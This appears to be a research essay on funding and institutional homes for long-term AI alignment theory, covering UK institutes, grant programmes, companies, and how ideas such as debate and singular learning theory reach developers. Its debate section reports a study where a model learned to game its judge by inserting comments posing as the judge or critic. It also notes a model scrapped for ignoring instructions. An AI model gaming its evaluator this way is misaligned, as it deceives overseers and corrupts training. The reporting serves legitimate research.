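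Its leaders gave way in August. According to The Stack, they wrote that it was their "duty" to use the institute's abilities to protect the country, but insisted that valuable work on health and the environment would continue. Three weeks later the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced she was leaving. *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (Times Higher Education, 2025) described a plan to replace many large projects with a smaller number of initiatives. The programme that followed in October covered defence, national security, health and the environment, and the institute appointed a former RAF air commodore to review its defence work (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*).

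This compromise did not satisfy UKRI, the institute's funder. In spring 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* found clear evidence of scientific excellence but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money unsatisfactory. The reviewers wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also recommended bringing back external scientific advice and agreeing a way to measure value for money. UKRI asked for a plan by September, which an independent assessor would then review. The institute opened a centre for defence AI in April, according to one of its job advertisements.

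By late 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's new direction was fairly settled. Its new chief executive, George Williamson, told The Guardian in October that national resilience would be the priority. According to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which relays the interview, he argued that Britain can't match the largest AI companies' spending but can build smaller models that it owns. He still wanted work on weather forecasting and agriculture, and described climate as part of national security. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory.

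The Turing kept its grant, and researchers whose subjects had fallen out of favour could keep working if they found a link to security. This was milder than FHI's closure, but it shows that a five-year funding commitment does little to fix what the money will be used for. The reviewers did not doubt the quality of the science, so excellent papers would not have protected these researchers.

Alignment theory might survive such a change better than environmental research, since armed forces need AI systems that do what their commanders intend. A group working on heuristic arguments could offer to estimate how often a military system will fail. An agent foundations group would find it harder to explain how its next definition helps national resilience. The Alan Turing Institute still has a directorate called Fundamental Research, but the post it advertised there in October, *Distinguished Scientist,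 Sovereign Language Modelling*, was for someone to work on language models for the nation.

### The Fraunhofer rule

Another way to keep public institutes useful is to tie their funding to outside demand, as Germany's Fraunhofer Society does with its roughly 75 institutes for applied research. Federal and state governments provide base funding for about 30% of their research costs, and the institutes earn the rest from companies and competitive public projects. Since the 1970s the society has also linked base funding to success in winning contracts, so an institute that loses its customers can expect less public money too.

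The rule lets customers, rather than ministers, judge whether research is useful. Slow research has to be paid for from the base funding, and the other teams have to replace every euro it uses with outside income. If an institute spends €10m a year, of which €3m is base funding, and its theorists earn nothing from outside, the other teams have to bring in the remaining €7m.

| Theorists' share of spending | Base funding left for other teams | Share of their own costs that other teams must earn |
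|---|---|---|
| None | €3m | 70% |
| 10% | €2m | 78% |
| 20% | €1m | 88% |
| 30% | Nothing | 100% |

In this example, the institute can afford a small theory group. At 20%, the other teams have almost no base funding to prepare their next projects, and they will probably ask why. If the theorists also reduce the institute's contract income, its base funding may shrink in later years.

FHI did some contract work. The reinsurer Amlin paid it £0.9m between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers who all relied on the same catastrophe models could put the whole financial system at risk. The team produced a scoring system for that risk. Amlin supplied about a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016, but Sandberg says the subject was not a natural fit, and FHI passed it to another group at Oxford.

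A safety institute on the Fraunhofer model could sell tests of AI models to governments, insurers and developers, and spend its base funding on theory. This arrangement would suit singular learning theory and heuristic arguments, which may produce tools for testers. Managers would have to resist moving theorists onto testing whenever demand for tests rose. The Alignment Research Center solved this problem by splitting in two. An institute that sold tests to frontier developers would also depend on their goodwill, as Resolution does for access to models.

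### Grants from the Alignment Project

A government can also fund slow research without moving the researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through the Alignment Project. AISI's own staff work mainly on other things. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the early government institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan centred on testing AI systems and that their research was mostly empirical. Grants to outside researchers let AISI support mathematics that it might struggle to justify doing itself.

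The project started in July 2025 with more than £15m. Its unusually varied backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty received funding, about one in 13 of all applications.

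Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, according to *The Alignment Project* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), and recipients could also get computing and regular advice from AISI's alignment researchers. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, the average grant of about £450,000 pays for one person for three years. That is too little to start an institute, but enough for a professor to bring a student or colleague into a new subject.

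Several of the winners are established academics in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the mathematics of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is what happens when designers can make a system forget things, which employers cannot do with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. An ordinary optimiser could reach any of many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. Theirs should reach solutions with known probabilities, and they will test whether this helps people steer training towards safer ones.

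Grants to professors who already have posts may be the best use of a university for long-horizon safety research. The university maintains the post, the grant funds time for a new question, and nobody has to build an institution inside a reluctant department. AISI's criteria are less suited to the most speculative work, because it is hard to call a project feasible when nobody knows how to begin, or actionable when it has no user. The criteria still admitted theory, since the 60 projects include mathematics and learning theory.

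OpenAI gave £5.6m, about a fifth of the total. It said its money would not influence which projects AISI chose. There is no sign that OpenAI interfered, and a formal process with outside reviewers makes interference harder. A developer has more influence over the next round, because it can decline to contribute again if it disliked the results.

The field is also small enough for advisers and applicants to overlap. Yoshua Bengio is on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, is among the 60 recipients. Any fund that wants the best-known alignment experts as advisers will have to manage such conflicts of interest.

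Continuity is the project's weakest point. When AISI announced the grants in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August, AISI said on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. By then, members of the team that ran the project had left to found Resolution, but that doesn't show why the plan changed. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) later reported another £120m for AISI, so it was not obviously running out of money, but nobody has promised theorists a share of the new funding.

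A project that takes years usually needs a second grant, and a researcher who moved into alignment in 2026 can't yet tell who will offer one. The political case for funding the work may also change. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defends alignment research by arguing that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. If adoption rises quickly anyway, a future minister may see less need to fund proofs about systems that don't exist yet.

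### LawZero and its two governments

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30m from philanthropists. It grew out of Mila, the AI institute he had founded in Quebec, and aims to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The Alignment Project funds part of this work, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Such a system could monitor AI agents built by others and block dangerous actions.

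In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed C$300m to LawZero, several times its starting funding. BetaKit reported that LawZero will open an office in Berlin, hire more scientists internationally and set up its own computing in Canada with two local data centre companies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that people build AI "on Canadian terms".

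LawZero says it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Nonprofit status keeps out shareholders who might want a product sooner, but it offers weaker protection against governments. The Alan Turing Institute is a charity with its own board, yet a letter from a minister was enough to start changing its direction.

LawZero has some advantages that the Turing lacked. It has two government funders, so it may be able to resist pressure from one of them, at least if neither provides nearly all its money. Its founder is among the world's best-known computer scientists, and the press would probably report a minister's attempt to pressure him. Both governments also want roughly what LawZero wants to build. Conflict is more likely if those aims diverge, for example if LawZero finds that Scientist AI works best as a public good for every country, or that a government's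 own AI systems are unsafe. BetaKit's report describes what the money will buy but mentions no protection for the research agenda in such a dispute. Terms that released the money on a fixed schedule, whatever the findings, would be better evidence of LawZero's independence than its nonprofit status is.

The deal suggests what kind of safety research can attract this much public money. Governments have some reason to worry about relying on foreign AI. Before Williamson's interview, Washington had temporarily blocked the release of Anthropic's latest models abroad. A national data centre and a Berlin office are visible responses to that worry. Scientist AI is ambitious, but a minister can describe it to voters as a machine that keeps other machines safe. Five mathematicians working on embedded agency would probably find it harder to get such funding, because they need no data centre and other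 countries can read their results for free.

### Block grants for independent institutes

Several American proposals would give public money to whole institutes and let them choose their own projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed 25 "X-Labs", each with $10m to $50m a year for seven years. The standard American grant for medical research pays about $600,000 a year for three to five years and requires applicants to specify a project in advance. IFP argues that these grants suit professors with small laboratories but fail teams that need engineers, shared equipment and freedom to change direction.

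There would be four kinds of award:

- **X01** would pay for basic science, and would choose people instead of projects.
- **X02** would pay a team to remove a defined bottleneck, much as a focused research organisation does.
- **X03** would pay organisations that pass money on to early ideas.
- **X04** would give new teams $1m to $3m to plan an institute and test the concept.

IFP designed X-Labs for the use of AI in science, and its main examples do not include safety theory. Still, an X01 lab would suit agent foundations better than almost any other public arrangement, because it would not have to meet milestones or find a customer and could hire mathematicians without a philosophy faculty's approval. One lab would receive between $70m and $350m over seven years, a range that includes Resolution's $160m.

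The proposal threatens slow research because it would let at most 70% of labs win a second term. Of 25 labs, at least eight would lose their grants even if all 25 were doing well. IFP wants to make room for newcomers, which is sensible across a whole scientific system. But labs in their fifth year would know they were competing with each other, and one with a half-finished theory might look weaker than one with a new dataset. Reviewers could reduce this problem by comparing basic science labs only with each other.

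Agencies could start X-Labs without a new law because they already have the power to sign flexible agreements outside the normal grant rules. In December 2025, the National Science Foundation announced a similar initiative called Tech Labs and asked for comments. Tech Labs would support full-time teams with more independence than a university project usually has. It is closer to X02 than to X01, since the foundation intends to tie the money to milestones and wants technologies that could create or reshape industries. A team building verification software could apply with some confidence, but one still looking for the right definition of an agent would face the same difficulty as in an ARPA programme.

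## Companies and investor money

A company can hire a theorist without a faculty's permission and raise more money than most governments or donors would give. But its investors expect it to become much more valuable, and if it earns nothing, it has to keep persuading them to put in more money. Both pressures make it hard to do research that has no obvious customer.

### How the need for revenue changes a research agenda

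Imagine a start-up of 20 theorists that has raised $12m and spends $6m a year. Its runway, the time until the money runs out, is two years. The founders have less time than that to produce something, because raising the next round may take six months. If they also want six months' money in reserve, they need good news for investors after about a year.

Most investors can't judge a half-finished theory, but they understand a paying customer. Suppose an AI developer offers a company $1m a year for a tool, built on the team's early work, that warns engineers when a training run is going wrong. The company has $6m left, so the deal would extend its runway only from 12 months to about 14. But a paying customer would show investors that somebody wants what the company makes, so the founders accept and move five theorists to work on the tool.

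The customer then asks for a faster version and for someone to answer questions at weekends. The new investors want five customers by next year. The founders hire engineers instead of theorists and move seven more researchers to the product. Eight of the original 20 still work on the theory, and their jobs are the easiest to cut if a sale falls through. Nobody decided to abandon the theory, and each step was reasonable for people trying to keep a company in business.

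The numbers are invented. A company can avoid this sequence if its product depends on progress in the theory, or if its founders keep control of the board and accept slow growth. A large company does not depend on a runway in this sense, but its theory group still has to compete for scarce computing and staff with teams that bring in revenue.

### What a public benefit corporation can prevent

Some AI companies try to protect their mission by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their charters. In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, directors of these companies must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025.

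Public benefit corporation status mainly allows directors to fund unprofitable research, but doesn't oblige them to. If they spend $50m on theory that earns nothing, they have a good defence against a shareholder who sues over lost profits. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, usually 2%, can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit, so neither the public nor the company's own researchers can enforce that duty. Shareholders also normally elect the directors and can vote to change the charter.

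A mission statement is even easier to change. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit.

Who appoints the board matters more. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Even so, a board cannot run a company without its staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff rebelled, Altman returned and several of the directors responsible left.

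None of these arrangements sets a budget for safety research. OpenAI had tried to do that a few months earlier with a public promise.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

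In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) drew on about six anonymous sources to explain what went wrong. Nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the final year. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing at a company that was growing fast. If OpenAI had delivered equal amounts each year while its yearly computing started at the July 2023 total and then doubled annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

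In practice the Superalignment team had to rely on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request extra computing between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source, the lack of computing held back its more ambitious ideas.

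Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the vote, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

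OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so this is largely one side's account. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Some sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their OpenAI shares. The company's departure agreements then allowed it to take back shares from former staff who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing the agreements.

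The episode is an imperfect guide to how a theory group would fare, because much of Superalignment's work was experimental and needed a lot of computing. Theorists who need little computing would have made fewer requests that managers could refuse, but they would have been more exposed to the change of approach that followed.

### What happened to the people and the later teams

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left. Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he planned to continue similar research. Schulman also went to Anthropic, but left about six months later for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also joined Thinking Machines. A research agenda can therefore continue after its team is disbanded if its leaders find another employer who wants it.

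OpenAI has since disbanded two other teams with related purposes. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had reassigned the seven members of a team created in 2024 to promote the company's mission. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage.

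Neither team did alignment theory, and moving people to other teams doesn't necessarily end their work. Safety researchers who work alongside product teams may even have more effect on the next model. But they also have more reason to work on that model's problems, and nobody in particular is responsible for questions that may matter in seven years.

### Which safety research companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, asked which kinds of safety research AI companies do and which they have reasons to do. They searched for papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, on their own websites or with an employee as first author. They found 80 and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 approaches. They then considered whether research in each approach would improve a company's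 reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Approaches, with number of papers | Share of the 80 | What Delaney and colleagues expected from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (31), mechanistic interpretability (19), robustness (10), safety evaluations (9) | 86% | Continued interest |
| Power-seeking (3), honesty (3), unlearning (2), control of untrusted models (0) | 10% | Somewhat more research |
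| Safety by design (2), model organisms (1), safety of interacting AI systems (0) | 4% | Little more reason to do it than before |

The popular approaches to AI safety have commercial uses. Work on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Robustness, which means behaving well on unusual inputs, lets companies sell AI for riskier tasks. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, may help engineers design better models. By contrast, research on "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem, could attract bad publicity and give a court evidence that the company knew its products might be unsafe.

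Agent foundations is part of "safety by design", a category that also includes provable guarantees and AI modelled on the human brain. The whole category produced two papers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little interest in it because it attracts little public attention, is hard for regulators to require and probably won't improve products soon.

Debate belongs to human feedback, the largest category, but the category's size makes companies' support for oversight theory look greater than it is. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the quicker methods in that category, because managers find techniques that still need years of research less attractive. Singular learning theory and heuristic arguments have no category of their own. The closest is interpretability, which companies can justify more easily.

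The count leaves out unpublished research, and a company may keep its most useful safety work secret. The search also missed some of DeepMind's work on interacting AI systems. Commercial incentives are only part of the explanation. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its history and values, and it has kept publishing research on model organisms despite the risks to its reputation.

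A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation or medical and financial uses, compared with 6% at universities.

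Strauss and colleagues complained that company research was too theoretical, meaning that it studied models in isolation from real users. Delaney and colleagues worried about the neglect of more fundamental work. Both can be right, because if companies favour research that helps them release the next model, they will neglect both studies of the harm it does after release and theory that may only matter several models later.

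### Why a theorist might still join one

Frontier developers have resources that no institute can match. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6bn, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. One per cent of that is $116m, more than the $108m base of Resolution's grant. Researchers inside a developer can also study unreleased models and their training records, and talk every day to the engineers who might use a result.

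Companies can adopt safety research quickly when it improves their products. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and developers adopted it widely because it made their models much more helpful. The main objection to doing safety research in companies is that methods that improve the product get money and staff, and the better product then attracts more investment in capability. If a theorist at a developer discovered how networks acquire their goals, the company could use the discovery to make models safer, more capable or both, and would decide whether to share it.

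Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a published defence can help attackers. But Strauss and colleagues found signs that developers increasingly keep research findings internal. Secrecy especially harms theory, because outside mathematicians can't challenge assumptions they haven't seen. Resolution's founders stayed outside AI companies partly to avoid narrow agendas and to be free to criticise.

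Companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3bn in the second quarter of 2026, yet in September it scrapped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions. Altman also ruled out a stock market listing that year, citing safety. These expensive decisions followed failures that everyone at the company could see. A missing theoretical result causes no visible failure, so it rarely gives managers a reason to delay anything.

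### Conjecture and Goodfire

A small safety company can try to choose a product that supports its research. Conjecture and Goodfire have done this in different ways.

Conjecture started in London in 2022 as an alignment research company. Its founders took money from investors and hoped to pay for the research by selling products. Its early research covered interpretability and new ways of thinking about language models. In 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription tool. Income from a tool like this can pay theorists, but customers who want accurate transcripts don't care whether the theorists make progress, and work on the improvements they ask for doesn't help with alignment.

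Conjecture's main research idea then became Cognitive Emulation. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) describes this as a design that limits an AI system's capabilities and makes it reason in ways people can understand and control. This research could become a product, because businesses may pay for an AI whose reasoning they can follow. But they will compare it with frontier models, so a small company must make its system useful enough to sell while limiting what it can do. Conjecture had moved from studying other people's models to designing an alternative to them, which is much more expensive.

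Goodfire was founded in San Francisco in 2024 to turn interpretability research into tools, and it stayed closer to its original subject. Its first platform, Ember, let customers inspect and adjust the features inside a model. In 2025 Goodfire raised $50m from investors including Anthropic.

In November 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings.

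Goodfire has had less reason than Conjecture to change its research subject, because AI developers want to know what happens inside their models. Revenue can still influence which questions Goodfire studies. A developer whose expensive training run is going wrong wants an explanation this week, and may care much less about a general theory of how networks form concepts. Debugging also helps the developer build a more capable model. A company like Goodfire could plausibly host work on singular learning theory as long as the theory kept producing better tools.

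Working inside a developer also limits what a company can publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes the terms given to Apollo Research, another of the four. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than publishing nothing, but other researchers may have to accept a result without seeing the evidence for it. Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but thought the access fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

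### Laboratories without products

Some investors will pay for years of research before a company sells anything. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI raised $1bn within four months, and investors later reportedly valued it at $32bn.

SSI had still shown no product or public demonstration when Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, bought a stake in July 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected the money to give it ten times as much computing power within 12 months. Singh, citing The Economist, puts Nvidia's investment at $5bn and SSI's total funding at $8bn, which is 50 times Resolution's grant.

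SSI is one of many new AI laboratories, or "neolabs". The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23bn in total. Under 35% of them (at most ten) had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code.

These figures are weaker evidence of investors' patience than they look. None of the companies was much more than two years old, and many ordinary technology start-ups take that long to release a product. Thinking Machines already sells one, a service called Tinker for customising AI models. The money is also concentrated. If the total includes SSI's $8bn and Thinking Machines' $2bn, the other 27 companies have about $480m each on average. Most neolabs are also not safety organisations.

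Even SSI may not put off releasing a product for long. By August 2026, Globes was speculating about a launch (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). SSI says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, but it publishes so little that outsiders can't tell how much of its research is about safety. So although SSI has shown that investors will let a famous scientist postpone a product, it is still unclear whether they will pay for alignment research.

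### What patient investors buy

An investor in SSI buys a small chance of owning part of a very valuable company. Investors valued OpenAI at $852bn in March 2026. If SSI had a 4% chance of becoming worth that much and was otherwise worthless, its expected value would be about $34bn, slightly more than its reported valuation. This calculation ignores how long investors would have to wait and the shares SSI would have to sell to later investors, but it shows why a company with no revenue can be valued so highly. The investors are betting that SSI will build very capable AI, because safety alone would not make it worth $852bn.

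They are also betting on Sutskever, whose earlier research helped make modern AI possible. Nvidia has further reasons to invest. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret research, so it knew more than most investors would. SSI had trained its systems on Google's chips but will now use Nvidia's. The two companies will also work together to improve Nvidia's chips. Nvidia may gain a large customer and useful technical advice even if SSI never finishes its product.

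A company that did only alignment theory would have little of this to offer. Suppose it needs $10m at the start of each year for seven years and has a 10% chance of success. For investors to expect a return of 20% a year, their stake would have to be worth about $1.55bn if the theory worked. If publication left investors with only 1% of the benefit, the theory would have to be worth $155bn to the world to give them that return.

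A company that develops a safety theory could earn more by keeping it secret or licensing it to a single developer. That would make the company more attractive to investors, but the research would be less useful because every other developer's systems would be as dangerous as before. The company could also sell a product that depends on the theory rather than the theory itself. For example, a company working on debate might publish its mathematics and charge for a system that checks the output of AI agents.

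Agent foundations researchers have no comparable service to sell. An investor might still hire them in the hope that a better theory of agency would help build more capable agents, but they would then be helping to build the systems whose dangers they had set out to reduce. A wealthy person who wants the theory for its own sake could buy shares and expect to lose the money, but a grant would cost the same and the researchers wouldn't have to look for a customer.

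## How results reach the developers of AI systems

Most of the theorists described so far work outside the companies that train frontier models. Their results can make those models safer only if somebody at a developer learns about them, tests them and changes how the company works. The table divides this process into five steps, generalised from the cases below.

| Step | Who normally pays | Where the work tends to stop |
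|---|---|---|
| Formal result | Universities, research councils, foundations | Its assumptions fit no real system, or few people outside the field can follow it |
| Version for small models | Nonprofits, academic grants, developers' research teams | The theorists have no engineers, or the method works only on toy problems |
| Test at large scale | Usually a developer | Outsiders lack the computing power and the access |
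| Adoption in training or evaluation | The developer | The method costs too much or delays a release |
| Lasting use | The developer, from its ordinary budget | A cheaper method replaces it, or its supporters leave |

Methods are especially likely to stall before they are tested at large scale. A university researcher who has published results on a small model gains little by repeating the work on a bigger one, and a developer has little reason to use scarce computing power on a method that has worked only on small models.

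### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, such as a good backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If two clips scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person preferred the first was:

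e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

The robot then practised using the reward model's scores, so nobody had to watch every attempt. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 used it to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to write summaries. In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, trained with the same method, the default for its paying customers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Anthropic and DeepMind published similar work on chatbots that year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

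This is the field's great success but a poor guide for theorists. The 2017 paper described an experiment, so there was no theorem to translate and the idea started at the second step. OpenAI also employed many of the researchers and paid for most of the later steps.

### Debate

Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2017 paper, joined Geoffrey Irving in proposing debate a year later, in *AI Safety via Debate*. They supported the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle questions in NP, a class whose answers are quick to check with the right evidence. If two perfect debaters argue, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class. The judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out exactly where the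 other went wrong.

"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment in which a judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

Theorists later found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that neither side could locate. Formal work on this problem is still going on, eight years after debate was proposed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits prover-estimator debate, a newer set of rules, with progress and proposes a further version.

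In early tests in 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to reading comprehension questions, though later experiments with skilled human debaters had better results. Studies with language models gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate between models not trained to debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

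Google DeepMind has since trained a fairly capable model through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave difficult mathematics problems to a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a weaker model as the judge. When the model earned rewards only for convincing the judge, it learned to cheat, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its answers contained comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever reward the answer lost, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

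| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Convince the judge | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Train directly on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and training on correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while the ordinary method's fell. This is valuable on tasks without an answer key, where a developer would not know when to stop training.

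The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Training was also slower, partly because half of it went to the critic. The test covered only mathematics, while oversight matters most for tasks whose answers nobody can easily check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges, but that its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy. Developers would probably need AI judges for most training, because people are too slow and expensive.

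A developer has therefore seriously tested debate, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover the version it tested. The DeepMind team used one critique and a verdict, without the detailed rules that the theorists' proofs depend on. Kenton and colleagues call their results an early step. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains released models using debate, though a company could do so without announcing it.

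### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistics and set it out in a 2009 book. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and its error is (*u* + *v*)². Raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount leaves the error unchanged, so the model behaves as if it had only one parameter. The share of parameter settings with an error below a small number ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is ½ for this model and would be 1 if the data fully constrained both parameters.

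Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues supplied the missing practical step in 2023 with a method for estimating it near a network's trained parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate as:

λ̂ = *n*β × (average error after random shifts − error before them)

Here *n* is the number of data samples, and β controls how strongly the procedure avoids shifts that raise the error. If the error rises only slightly, many nearby settings work about as well.

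Researchers first used the estimate to mark stages of learning in small language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that others have now applied this and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Pythia is a family of open models that the nonprofit EleutherAI built for research. Frontier models are probably far larger, though their developers rarely publish their sizes.

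Running the method on a large model doesn't prove that it measures the right thing there. Ji and colleagues found that, at this scale, the standard procedure can shift each parameter by several times its own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the result no longer describes parameter values close to those of the trained model. They then restricted the shifts and followed 144 components of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model through 154 stages of training, while it learned to match brackets. For comparison, they disabled each component to find out what it did.

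Changes in a simple measure of how steeply the error rises had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. But much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model, and researchers can calculate that measure without singular learning theory. A count closer to λ was more informative about individual components, but it did not track the growth of a component that had already taken on its role. An engineer could perhaps use such measurements to notice that something is changing during training, but would still need other methods to find out what.

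### Why five years is not the typical lag

The safety idea in the 2017 paper took five years to reach practice in InstructGPT. That figure depends heavily on which events you choose as the start and end, so it may not be the normal time for a safety idea to reach practice.

| Idea | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | An earlier proposal to learn from an expert's preferences, 2011 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 11 |
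| Human preferences | The OpenAI and DeepMind paper, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 5 |
| Debate | Proposal, 2018 | DeepMind's training test, 2026 | 8, with no known adoption |
| Singular learning theory | Watanabe's book, 2009 | A practical estimate, 2023 | 14 |
| Singular learning theory | A practical estimate, 2023 | Use on a 9-billion-parameter model, 2026 | 3, with no known adoption |

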